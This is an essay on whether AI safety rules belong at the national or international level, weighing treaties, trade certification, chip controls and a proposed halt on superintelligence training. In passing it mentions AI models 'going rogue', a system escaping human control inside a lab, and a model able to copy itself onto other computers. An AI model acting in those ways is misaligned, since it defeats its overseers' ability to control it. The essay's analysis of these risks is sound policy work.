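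More importantly, the consent argument leaves out most of the people affected. Kratsios said proudly that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Those users live with decisions made by American companies and by officials they cannot vote for. In July 2026 Guterres complained of an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (Guterres, in *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). People who avoid AI products haven't consented either, and a pandemic or a cyberattack could still reach them.

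If consent matters, it is a reason for Americans to decide which rules govern America, but also for people elsewhere to have some say over dangers that start in America. It is hard to satisfy both demands.

### What Barbados can do alone

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the second demand concrete when she hosted a UN summit on AI safety in Bridgetown in November 2026. Berliner Zeitung reports that she said an AI lab should pay if its agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, hacks a bank in Barbados. She also said that her government needs an off-switch, and that the power to switch off a system should be a condition of buying it.

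A purchase condition could work for a system that the Barbadian government or a local firm buys. It wouldn't stop the agent that hacks the bank, because Barbados never bought it and somebody abroad is probably running it. Liability covers this case better, but a Barbadian court would have to collect from a company that may have no assets on the island. Italy hasn't managed to collect from Clearview. In both cases Barbados would need help from the country where the company is based.

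In July 2026, after OpenAI models had gone rogue, American lawmakers proposed letting the government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools that may threaten the public (Nationnews' *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026)). The US government could send such an order to a company within its jurisdiction, but Mottley's version would depend on a seller accepting her terms for Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people.

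Liability also works best for limited harms. A company could compensate a bank for its losses, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. Liability could still make a developer more careful, but damages larger than the amount that would bankrupt it would add no further incentive.

Mottley said that only governments willing to regulate and legislate can rein in the concentration of power, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. She does not want to hand that job to the UN, and in that respect she agrees with the defenders of national rules. A small state lacks the leverage to make its laws matter to a foreign developer, but it can gain some by joining others. Wheatley argues that one position from CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, carries much more weight than 15 states speaking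 separately.

International forums don't automatically give small countries a voice. The World Bank cites a 2024 UN analysis of seven AI agreements and initiatives outside the UN system, which found that seven rich countries were party to all of them and 118 countries were party to none. For those 118, an international rule may be just as foreign as an American one. The UN does better on attendance, though attending doesn't guarantee influence. According to Berliner Zeitung, Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never taken part in an AI debate before.

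### Agreement among 193 states

Supporters of national rules can cite UN officials who doubt that countries will agree on global ones. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, Annalena Baerbock, president of the General Assembly, was asked how the UN could give poorer countries real power over AI. She replied that the UN is always the sum of its 193 members, and that agreement among them is "almost impossible". *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports the view of Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN's telecommunications agency, that binding global frameworks are essentially unachievable in the current political climate.

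The record on autonomous weapons supports the case for national rules. Shortly before the Bridgetown summit, governments extended their Geneva talks on these weapons to 2028. Even an agreed text may have lost most of its content, because every government must accept it. Chatham House notes that critics said this about the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology.

National lawmaking isn't fast either. The EU adopted its AI Act in May 2024, but most of its duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027. The United States still has no general federal law on AI. The Philippine government needed only five days partly because it used a law it already had. A fairer comparison is between a new treaty and a new statute. The statute would usually still be faster, but by less than Baerbock's remark suggests.

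The number 193 is also somewhat misleading, since an agreement between the two countries with most of the computing power would be useful. Baerbock was describing the UN, so her remark doesn't show that every international agreement is nearly impossible. She also said that "we would never be able to build this again", apparently meaning the UN, which sounds more like a reason to look after it than to bypass it.

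*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023), a study for the free-market think tank R Street, calls control through a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". Thierer argues that it is unlikely to work because many nations will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing. He considers it unwise because enforcement could create dangers such as mass surveillance and hostility between states, and could block inventions that reduce other risks. One proposal that alarmed him included airstrikes on data centres.

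These are good reasons to distrust a world regulator with the power to ban AI research. They apply less to modest agreements, and Thierer himself recommends constant dialogue, informal norms and cooperation among small groups of countries.

They also provide little support for strict national rules, which do little about the danger if rivals will never hold back. Thierer wants the United States to keep pace with its adversaries, and by default he would let people develop AI without prior approval. His examples of how regulation "clobbered the learning curve", a phrase he takes from a historian of technology, are nuclear power, nanotechnology and aviation in the United States, where the regulators were mostly American. Much of his case against a global regulator therefore also applies to tough domestic law, and anyone who uses it to argue for such law will have to answer those objections.

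### Learning from different rules

The last premise is that governments learn what works from the variety of national rules. The rules do differ. By 2026, six economies outside the EU had passed general AI laws, according to the World Bank. Japan's law has no penalties and relies on publicly naming offenders. South Korea's places duties on AI in sensitive sectors such as health, but bans no uses. Kazakhstan's follows the EU's risk levels and adds duties for highly autonomous systems.

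So far these experiments have produced few results. The laws are new, there is little information about enforcement, and the EU has postponed many of the duties in its own law. The World Bank thinks it is too early to recommend any of them as a model for developing countries. It recommends experimenting but warns that incompatible rules raise costs and could, in extreme cases, drive companies out of smaller markets.

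Waiting longer will help with common harms such as fraud or discrimination, but much less with catastrophes. Suppose a country's lax rules add one percentage point to the risk of a global catastrophe each year. There would still be about a 90% chance of ten years passing without that catastrophe, so a good record would be very weak evidence that the country's rules were safe. If the catastrophe did happen, it would also strike countries with strict rules, so comparing outcomes across countries would reveal little about which rules worked better.

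Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, thinks governments are regulating AI before they understand its risks. He proposes a cycle in which research informs regulation, and regulation then funds research into the remaining questions. His example is car safety. American researchers use accident reports to design crash tests, regulators use the results to update their standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests.

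Frazier would make the research international because national bodies lack the money, expertise and independence to study risks for the whole world. He considers two models. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, brings scientists together in one place, which would be expensive and would suit AI research poorly because it is spread across many places. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) periodically convenes experts to agree on what the evidence shows. Frazier prefers the IPCC model, and the UN now has a scientific panel on AI that roughly resembles it.

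Frazier's proposal is a sensible division of labour for many risks. Governments could use shared evidence even if they refused common rules. But cars are a forgiving example, because each crash does limited harm and people can learn from it to improve the next model. According to Stokel-Walker, the UN panel itself warned in July 2026 that the evidence governments need for good AI rules may arrive too late to be useful. "Research first" is therefore safest where mistakes are small enough to learn from. Frazier also criticises the EU and the American states for regulating too early, just as he would criticise a premature treaty, so he isn't really arguing for national regulation either.

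### How one market's rules reach other countries

National rules can affect firms abroad without a treaty, usually because those firms want to sell in the jurisdiction that made the rules. People often call this extraterritorial reach the Brussels effect, because the EU is the usual example.

1. A jurisdiction with a large market makes a safety rule a condition of selling there. A foreign company complies if the market is worth more to it than the cost of complying.
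2. The company compares the cost of following the rule everywhere with the cost of maintaining a second, laxer version for other countries.
3. If one version is cheaper, the company adopts the stricter one worldwide.

Suppose a company earns 100 a year in a large market, and obeying a rule there costs 10. It will comply. Following the rule in the rest of the world would cost another 15, while keeping a separate, laxer version for those countries would cost 20. The company therefore sells the stricter version everywhere, and people in countries with no such rule also benefit. If a separate version cost only 5, they would get the laxer one. If a small country where the company earned 3 a year introduced a rule that cost 10 to follow, the company would leave.

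Training a frontier model twice is very expensive, so if one country regulates training, companies are likely to follow its rule worldwide. They can more easily follow a rule about labels or filters in that country alone, because they can change these according to where the user is.

A law can also extend its reach abroad when other governments copy it. Chatham House says that the Brussels effect has yet to materialise in AI and that many potential imitators have turned away from hard regulation, which seems slightly too strong. South Korea, Kazakhstan and Vietnam have adopted risk levels similar to those in the EU's law, and Chatham House notes that most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. But the code is non-binding, and a law that resembles the EU's may be much weaker in practice.

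National rules are limited by a company's ability to refuse to sell in a country. After a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta in 2025 for violating consumer and privacy laws, Meta said it might withdraw from the country, according to the World Bank. Nigeria has more than 200 million people, so a smaller country would have even more reason to worry. Governments can gain leverage by setting the same condition together. President Emmanuel Macron has argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call, a set of AI safety pledges, before they get access to markets, according to dpa-AFX. This would use market power as a national rule does, but it would require an international agreement first.

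A more serious limit for existential risk is that companies don't sell every model they build. A developer might use its most capable system only for its own research, including research on the next system. A foreign government that regulates sales would have no power over that system, however large its market. If the system escaped human control inside the company, it could still endanger everyone. Only the host country's law, or an agreement the host had joined, could require inspections while the system was used only internally.

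This kind of influence is also hard to reconcile with the argument from consent. Lamanauskas says that without binding global rules, what remains is "national frameworks applied globally". A Kenyan whose AI assistant follows rules made in Brussels didn't vote for those rules. The result may be good for Kenyans, but anyone who opposes global rules because they lack local consent can't easily rely on extraterritorial rules to deal with cross-border risks.

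### What Washington and Beijing will accept

Chatham House argues that enforceable AI agreements are politically untenable for both leading powers "at present". The United States hosts many of the largest AI companies and has no incentive to restrain them through an agreement, since it could regulate them at home. China can't accept verification that would give outsiders access to training processes or to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

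This is plausible as a description of current politics. Kratsios' speech supports the American half of the claim. Berliner Zeitung reports that the two governments are setting up an AI hotline, but talking in an emergency is a much smaller commitment than accepting inspections.

The reasons are weaker than the conclusion. The United States can regulate American companies at home, but its laws can't restrain Chinese developers. It would gain that restraint from an agreement, and whether this is worth what it would have to give up depends on how dangerous American leaders think the race is. China's objection applies to one intrusive form of verification. Inspectors who counted chips or monitored the power use of data centres would learn less about a company's secrets, but also less about what it was doing.

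Even if Chatham House is right about both governments, it has shown only that an agreement is difficult. Two countries in a prisoner's dilemma can both refuse a deal that would leave them better off. The American refusal is also part of the difficulty, so the US government can't reasonably cite it as evidence that global rules are a bad idea.

The difficulty of reaching a treaty matters for deciding what to do next. If no treaty is possible for ten years, a government that fears catastrophe should pass domestic law in the meantime. But domestic law faces political obstacles too. Chatham House describes a US administration that prefers to shield its industry from any regulation, an EU moving from safety towards competitiveness, and a British government that promised AI regulation and then concentrated on attracting American investment. If government resistance showed that international rules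 were undesirable, it would show the same about many national rules.

Chatham House expects that durable international governance may emerge only after a crisis has made inaction worse than coordination. Waiting for a crisis would be bearable if it were a cyberattack that closed the banks for a week, but an agreement might come too late to help if it were an AI system that nobody could stop.

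## Which rules belong at which level

Most serious proposals for governing AI fall between a single world regulator and separate rules in each of 193 countries. For any rule, somebody has to decide what it requires, measure whether a model meets it, inspect the company and punish a breach. Governments can share some of these jobs and do the rest nationally, as they do with airlines. A UN agency sets safety standards and audits governments, but only governments can ban an unsafe airline from their airspace.

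### Tests for moving a rule upwards

International cooperation is slow and expensive, so it helps to know which policy areas justify it. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) examines nine areas for four reasons for states to cooperate: harms that cross borders, companies that move to avoid strict rules, unequal capacity to govern, and incompatible national standards. It finds strong benefits from cooperation in overseeing the companies that provide computing power, tracing the origin of content, evaluating models, monitoring incidents and managing risk. The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, tracing training data, distributing chips and reducing bias.

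These factors show where states would gain from cooperating, but not whether they could tell if a partner was cheating. Unequal capacity is also a better reason to lend poorer countries inspectors than to take decisions away from them. With those two changes, four questions help to decide whether a rule should be international:

- How much of the harm from breaking the rule would fall on other countries?
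- Would a country with a strict rule lose companies or technical progress to countries with lax ones?
- Does the rule work only if everyone measures the same thing in the same way?
- Can other countries find out whether a government is enforcing the rule?

A common measurement requires less agreement than a common rule, since two countries can use the same test and set different pass marks. *Position* (2026) argues for shared technical standards because, without them, the same system may count as low risk in one country and high risk in another, so its developer has to repeat assessments and can't be sure what the law requires. It proposes a shared, machine-readable way of describing risks, which would leave each country's laws in place.

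Verification matters most when honest countries suffer from other countries' cheating. Norway loses very little if it reports its AI incidents and a neighbour hides its own, but the United States may lose a great deal if it stops training larger models and China secretly carries on.

A rule should probably pass these tests by a clear margin before it becomes international, given the drawbacks for sovereignty, speed and experimentation that Bengio and colleagues also list.

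### Five kinds of rule

Applied to five kinds of rule, the tests give roughly the following answers. They are judgements, and some of them are debatable.

| Rule | Harm abroad | Race to lax rules | Common measurement | Verification | Suitable level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for weapons-related abilities before release | Potentially enormous | Strong | Essential, but test details are dangerous to share | Possible with access to the model | Shared danger levels, national testing |
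| Reporting serious incidents | Large when many countries use the same model | Moderate | Essential | Weak, but cheating does limited damage | Shared definitions and format, national duty to report |
| Limits on the largest training runs | Potentially enormous | Very strong | Essential | Possible while training needs many chips | Agreement that includes the United States and China, national enforcement |
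| Child safety | Moderate | Moderate | Useful for tracing illegal images | Fairly easy for products on sale | National law with police cooperation |
| Copyright | Mostly financial | Moderate | Limited | Hard, because training data is often secret | National law above existing treaty minimums |

Copyright is the clearest case for national rules because a bad copyright rule mostly moves money between authors and AI companies, and a legislature can correct it later. Its effects do cross borders, since a developer could train a model in a country that lets it copy books freely and then sell the model everywhere. The Berne Convention, a copyright treaty from 1886, already sets minimum standards. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, expect much of the response to AI's effects on intellectual property to come from national governments.

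Child safety calls for some rules at each level. Abusive images cross borders, so police forces need to work together, and shared methods of tracing content would help them. A chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice is easier to regulate nationally, because a regulator can test and block the product, and because countries can reasonably disagree about how old children should be to use one.

Incident reports are most useful when governments share them, because a failure in one country is a warning to every other country that uses the same model. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) reports that documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from more people using AI or from journalists paying more attention, but nobody can tell how much without an agreed definition of an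 incident and a duty to report it.

Companies will sometimes hide incidents. A United Nations (2025) brief on verification warns that self-reporting doesn't replace external oversight, and lists whistleblower protection among the ways to check companies' claims. Even a complete report wouldn't settle who pays for the harm. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) finds that the law on responsibility and compensation is underdeveloped for AI harms that cross borders.

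#### Where the tests conflict

Testing for weapons-related abilities is harder to assign to one level. The case for a single international test is that the possible harm abroad is enormous, and other governments would want to know that a pass in California means the same as a pass in Shanghai. But a good test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain information that would also help them make one, and spies or criminals who obtained the results would know which models are worth stealing. Each additional government that sees the test or its results therefore adds to the danger the test is meant to reduce.

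Governments should share as much of the rule as they can without revealing hazardous details. They could agree on which abilities are unacceptable and what a developer must do if a model has them, while national institutes keep the test questions secret. Institutes in two friendly countries could check each other's work. Britain and the United States planned at least one such joint exercise in 2024. Governments may agree fairly easily on the prohibition itself, since the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* lists help with weapons development among the red lines that leading American and Chinese scientists support.

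Other countries would still have to trust a test they couldn't see. A government that didn't trust it could apply its own law to foreign developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* suggests covering companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom. That would be a useful backstop, but any one country's market power is limited.

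### Many bodies with nobody in charge

The loosest way to organise international AI governance is a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with no authority over one another. Climate policy already works like this, with a UN convention, a scientific panel, development banks and a coalition of cities each doing part of the job. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) divides AI governance into four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing benefits and protecting collective security, which includes preparing for existential risks.

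Different groups of countries can handle different functions. The UN could set standards that nearly everyone accepts, and the G7 could treat those as a minimum and adopt stricter ones. Countries could report their AI laws to a UN clearing house, much as they report subsidies to the World Trade Organization. Almost all binding law would stay national.

A small club of countries can still have global influence. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering. It has no treaty, but it publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks reduce their dealings with those on its blacklist. The International Monetary Fund and the UN Security Council later accepted its standards. The Carnegie Endowment suggests rating countries' AI rules in a similar way, so that companies would hesitate to invest where the rules are weak.

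The case for many bodies is also practical. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) observes that no central body has the capacity or authority to coordinate all this work. Kerry and colleagues compare a network of institutions to the internet, because another forum can carry on if one stalls, just as information can take another route if a connection fails.

The comparison works well for sharing evidence and drafting standards, but badly for stopping an uncontrollable system. Evidence can spread through any one of several organisations, but a dangerous developer can proceed as long as one country allows it. If eight organisations publish guidance on loss of control and none can stop a training run, adding a ninth like them won't help. To stop such a system, a regime complex would need at least one body with some power over the countries that host frontier developers.

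### Certifying countries

Trade could supply that power. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave those countries to regulate companies. The scheme has four steps:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a country must regulate frontier AI.
2. It checks each country's laws and regulators, and certifies those that meet the standards.
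3. Certified countries ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.
4. In a stronger version, a country must put these trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate.

Treaties are often hard to enforce because punishing a country that breaks one usually also hurts the countries that impose the punishment, so each government hopes that another will do it. The fourth step would make the punishment automatic, and governments would need to take political action to prevent it.

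Suppose lax rules save a country 20 a year, while its AI companies earn 70 a year in certified countries: 40 in the largest market, 20 in the second largest and 10 elsewhere. The country will adopt strict rules, because refusing would cost it 70 to save 20. If the largest market leaves the scheme, the country would still lose 30 by leaving, so it stays. If the second largest leaves too, the country would lose only 10 by leaving, so it leaves as well. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that, in the stronger version, a key state's departure could set off such a cascade.

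National regulators would do most of the daily work, licensing large training runs, the companies that carry them out and big data centres. Domestic law would set penalties and liability. Trager and colleagues, for example, suggest licensing models whose training takes more than 10²⁴ FLOP. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, and the total used in training is a rough guide to a model's power. A small country could ask the international organisation to monitor its companies, but would still have to punish any violations itself.

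This division of labour also protects secrets. American inspectors would visit American laboratories, so the international body wouldn't need to see inside them. But the body would still need some technical knowledge to set good standards. An improvement in algorithms can make an old FLOP limit too high, and the country that discovers the improvement may not want to explain it to a body that includes its rivals.

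The precedents are encouraging but don't prove much. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, but Trager and colleagues admit that money laundering is hard to measure, so it is unclear whether the better laws reduced it. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous rise in passengers, but aircraft also improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes.

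The scheme would fail if the largest markets refused to join or couldn't agree on standards. Software is also harder to stop at a border than cargo. A larger gap is that the proposal excludes AI built under a state's direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. A government that wanted to escape the rules could move its most dangerous project into a military programme. Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because they expect arms control to take longer. They are probably right about that, but a superintelligent system would be no less dangerous if an army controlled it.

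### Using chips as leverage

Chips are easier to control than software. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions that all rely on access to the advanced chips frontier developers need.

Domestic regulation would come first, starting with a requirement that companies notify their government before any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit in Trager and colleagues' example. Regulators might later require risk assessments, approve the largest runs in advance and decide whether a finished model is safe to release. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would then harmonise these national systems, monitor them and help spread AI's benefits. It might eventually inspect data centres.

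A Secure Chips Agreement would give the agency leverage. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries may not export nuclear material to states that don't accept IAEA safeguards. Under Belfield's version, countries could import large quantities of the best AI chips only if they complied with the AI agency's safeguards. This is plausible because, according to Belfield, many steps in making these chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Stockpiling wouldn't help a country for long, because new generations of chips quickly make the old ones uncompetitive.

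Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by sending it a coded challenge and timing the reply. A chip smuggled from Europe to China would take measurably longer to respond to a signal from Europe.

The fourth institution is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and leading AI companies would train frontier models together. The closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, which the United States developed with allied governments and private contractors. Belfield ranks this option above private or purely national projects for legitimacy, safety and peacefulness, but last for feasibility. He considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, and also expects the international agency to start without China.

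That omission is the scheme's main weakness. An American-led alliance that pools its chips to build human-level AI may look more threatening to China than a few competing American companies. Belfield hopes that a clear lead would let the partnership take its time over safety, but a rival that fears permanent defeat may race harder or steal the technology. Countries without chips might also resent a system that lets others decide whether they can have them, as many resent the nuclear treaty.

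The domestic rules that the scheme builds on have also proved less durable than Belfield assumed. When he wrote, an American executive order used the 10²⁶ threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield says the scheme would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge clusters of chips.

### Stopping the largest training runs

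A safety agency and a licensing system both assume that regulators can recognise a safe superintelligence project. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody can yet do this and proposes a halt that might last decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

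Their draft agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict enough to have prohibited the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using existing models, and developers could continue working on specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

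Members would have to find the world's AI chips, using purchase records, power consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 500 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Small laboratories could therefore keep working, but a secret frontier project would need many more chips.

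The United States and China would lead an executive council, which could later admit others. Each member would pass its own prohibitions and enforce them with its own police and inspectors. The coalition would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

Limiting chips isn't enough, because algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without monitoring. So they would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Policing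 research this way is far more intrusive than counting chips, and inspectors would probably struggle to detect a good idea that a researcher kept secret.

In this case the tests conflict, and dividing the rules between levels can't resolve the conflict. The possible harm abroad and the danger of a race are as large as they could be, which strongly favours an international limit. But verification is barely feasible, and it gets harder as chips spread and algorithms improve. A weak agreement might be worse than none if it held back careful countries while a secret project caught up. On the other hand, Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. How much uncertainty about cheating a government should accept therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

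The proposal would also fail if either superpower stayed out, if a member ran a successful covert project, or if a new kind of AI needed few chips. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. They suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, which would be useful even if the full halt never happened.

### Weak forums and powerful ones

When international bodies overlap, a government that dislikes strict rules can engage in forum shopping, which means choosing the weakest body or setting up a new one. The Carnegie Endowment warns that rivals such as the United States and China are especially prone to this. If the G7 set one standard and a group around China set an easier one, a third country could join the easier group and still say it followed international rules. The United Nations University likewise expects companies to look for gaps between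 treaties, national laws and industry standards.

Kerry and colleagues see duplication as an advantage because it produces natural experiments in which some efforts succeed and others fail. Like the same argument for differing national rules, this is reasonable for incident reports or child safety but not for limits on dangerous training runs. Forum shopping is also less attractive when the stricter group controls something others need, such as chips or a large market.

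Creating one central body would leave fewer forums to choose from but make mistakes harder to correct. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, draw on the history of other international regimes and conclude that locking in a badly designed institution could be worse than fragmentation. The risk of locking in a bad design is higher for AI because a fixed FLOP limit soon becomes outdated.

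A body that can change its rules quickly usually gives few governments a veto. Scher and colleagues' council could act fast because only the United States and China would have to agree at first, but the other 191 members of the UN might object to letting those two decide what everyone may build. Trager and colleagues would reserve seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries while still giving the rest a say, which is fairer but probably slower. Large companies may also gain influence over the details of the rules, since they can afford to send experts to every meeting. *Position* warns that standards can entrench these companies and shut out smaller firms and poorer countries.

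The most serious fear is that the powers needed to stop superintelligence would help an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would centralise computing infrastructure and track researchers. They reply that without the agreement, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. This reply is strong if superintelligence is close and somebody could control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the world would live with the surveillance for a long time before getting the benefit.

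Governments may make this choice in response to a crisis. Chatham House notes that the Chernobyl disaster led to agreement on nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 to new rules for banks. It adds that responses to a crisis work best when they can build on existing institutions. A modest body that already handled incident reports and joint testing would be an obvious candidate for emergency powers after an AI disaster. Governments would be wise to agree in advance on how those powers would end.

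## What traction means, and how often lawmakers and leaders raise the risk

Governments will build international bodies for AI only if they take the danger seriously. Speeches alone are a poor guide to where concern about existential risk has influence, because a president who warns the UN about runaway AI may go home and cut the budget of the only office that tests it.

### Six steps from speech to conduct

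Traction is the degree to which a concern moves beyond speeches and changes texts, commitments, institutions, law and conduct. It has six steps:

1. Mention: a leader, minister or legislator raises the risk in public.
2. Wording in an agreed text: a group of governments, or a parliament, adopts a text that names the risk.
3. A specific commitment: a government or company promises something that an outsider could check, such as testing a model for a particular ability before release.
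4. An institution with staff: a government pays people to work on the risk, and they carry on when the news moves to something else.
5. A binding rule: a law or order requires a developer to do something and sets a penalty for refusing.
6. Changed conduct: a developer or government does something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release or guarding a model better.

A country can take five of these six steps without making anyone safer. A prime minister might tell the General Assembly that AI could end humanity. Her government might then sign a declaration with 40 others, promise to test frontier models and open an institute with 60 staff, and parliament might require safety tests for every model on sale. But the country's only frontier developer might change nothing, because it already runs stricter tests on the models it sells and keeps its most capable model for its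 own research, where the law doesn't apply.

In a neighbouring country, no minister has ever mentioned extinction. An official who is worried about cyberattacks on hospitals and banks uses an old export law to hold back a model for two months, and in that time the developer fixes a flaw that would have let the model copy itself onto other computers. A researcher who counted speeches would find no concern there, yet conduct changed more than it did next door. That change still shouldn't be credited to concern about existential risk, because the official was worried about something else.

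The reasons developers give for their conduct can mislead too. Suppose a company announces a six-month delay for safety when it was also short of chips. The delay counts as traction only if the company would have released the model sooner without the concern, and outsiders can rarely find that out.

Governments can skip steps, as the neighbouring country did, and they can go backwards, as the United States did when Trump revoked the executive order that set a threshold for large training runs. But most available numbers are about mentions, because speeches are public and easy to count.

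### 135 leaders, or 128, or 122

Representatives of nearly every country speak in the UN General Assembly's general debate each September. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said 135 leaders raised concerns over AI during the 2026 high-level week, compared with three in 2017. "Concerns" may overstate what he counted, because in his interview with Goldberg he said that 135 countries "mentioned AI, including its risks", up from close to 50 in 2025. That count could include a speech that praised AI in farming for a paragraph and mentioned deepfakes in one sentence.

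Other counts differ. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports that Khalilur Rahman, the president of the General Assembly, said 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five delegations four years earlier. News' *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026) cites an analysis that found references to AI in the speeches of 122 countries. These totals are close enough to make it clear that attention to AI rose sharply.

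These counts are less reliable for finer comparisons. Rahman said that more delegations had discussed AI than climate change. A day later his spokesperson told reporters that, on preliminary numbers, more than 60% of speakers had mentioned AI and nearly three quarters had highlighted climate challenges. Either one of the statements is wrong, or his office used different definitions of a mention. The word "leaders" is also imprecise, because only 113 of the 194 speakers in the debate were heads of state or government. If Gill was counting those speeches, at least 22 of his 135 leaders held some other office.

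The bigger difficulty is that the speakers worried about very different things. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI, while South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" in which everyone would share the benefits. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported calls to slow frontier development but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked the power of a handful of technology companies, according to Global Times, and Macron wanted countries to be able to audit the models they use.

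A tally of concerns could reasonably include all of these speeches, but only Pakistan's position is obviously connected to catastrophe, and Pakistan also complained about access. Rahman summed up the main themes as control, accountability and equitable access. "Control" could mean human control over AI systems or could just as well mean control of the technology by a few companies and countries.

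A speaker can also mention the risk in order to dismiss it. Trump told the Assembly that people who had exaggerated global warming were now saying that "AI is going to kill us all", though he accepted that every major new technology brings challenges (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Software that searched the speeches for talk of human extinction would probably flag his, and a careless researcher would then record one of the week's most hostile speeches as a sign of concern.

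These counts all measure attention to AI, not concern about existential risk. A large part of that attention went to inequality, corporate power and development.

Even a careful count of warnings would be weak evidence of what governments intend to do. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017), which introduced a collection of general debate speeches for researchers, notes that these speeches, unlike votes in the Assembly, have no formal connection to UN decisions. The paper also quotes diplomats who value the debate for this reason, since it lets a country speak its mind without pressure from others. But governments also use the debate to improve how other states see them. A warning about AI therefore shows mainly that a government wants others to associate it with that concern.

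### What legislators talk about

Researchers have studied parliaments more carefully, but mostly with other questions in mind. In *When Politicians Talk AI*, Suter, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. They assembled a new set of transcripts, used language-processing software to find patterns, and read passages themselves to interpret how politicians framed AI.

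Talk about AI rose steeply in all four legislatures after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. American legislators emphasised defence, Singaporean legislators linked AI to innovation and the workforce, and members of the European Parliament focused on ethical governance. Swiss legislators said relatively little about AI and spoke mostly about regulation.

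Existential risk is not among these findings. The ethics and regulation category might include a warning about extinction, but it would also include a complaint about biased hiring software. The results don't show that politicians who talked about ethics or defence were worried about humanity's survival. They are evidence against the crude claim that national politicians care only about growth, since economic innovation stood out as a priority in just one of the four legislatures.

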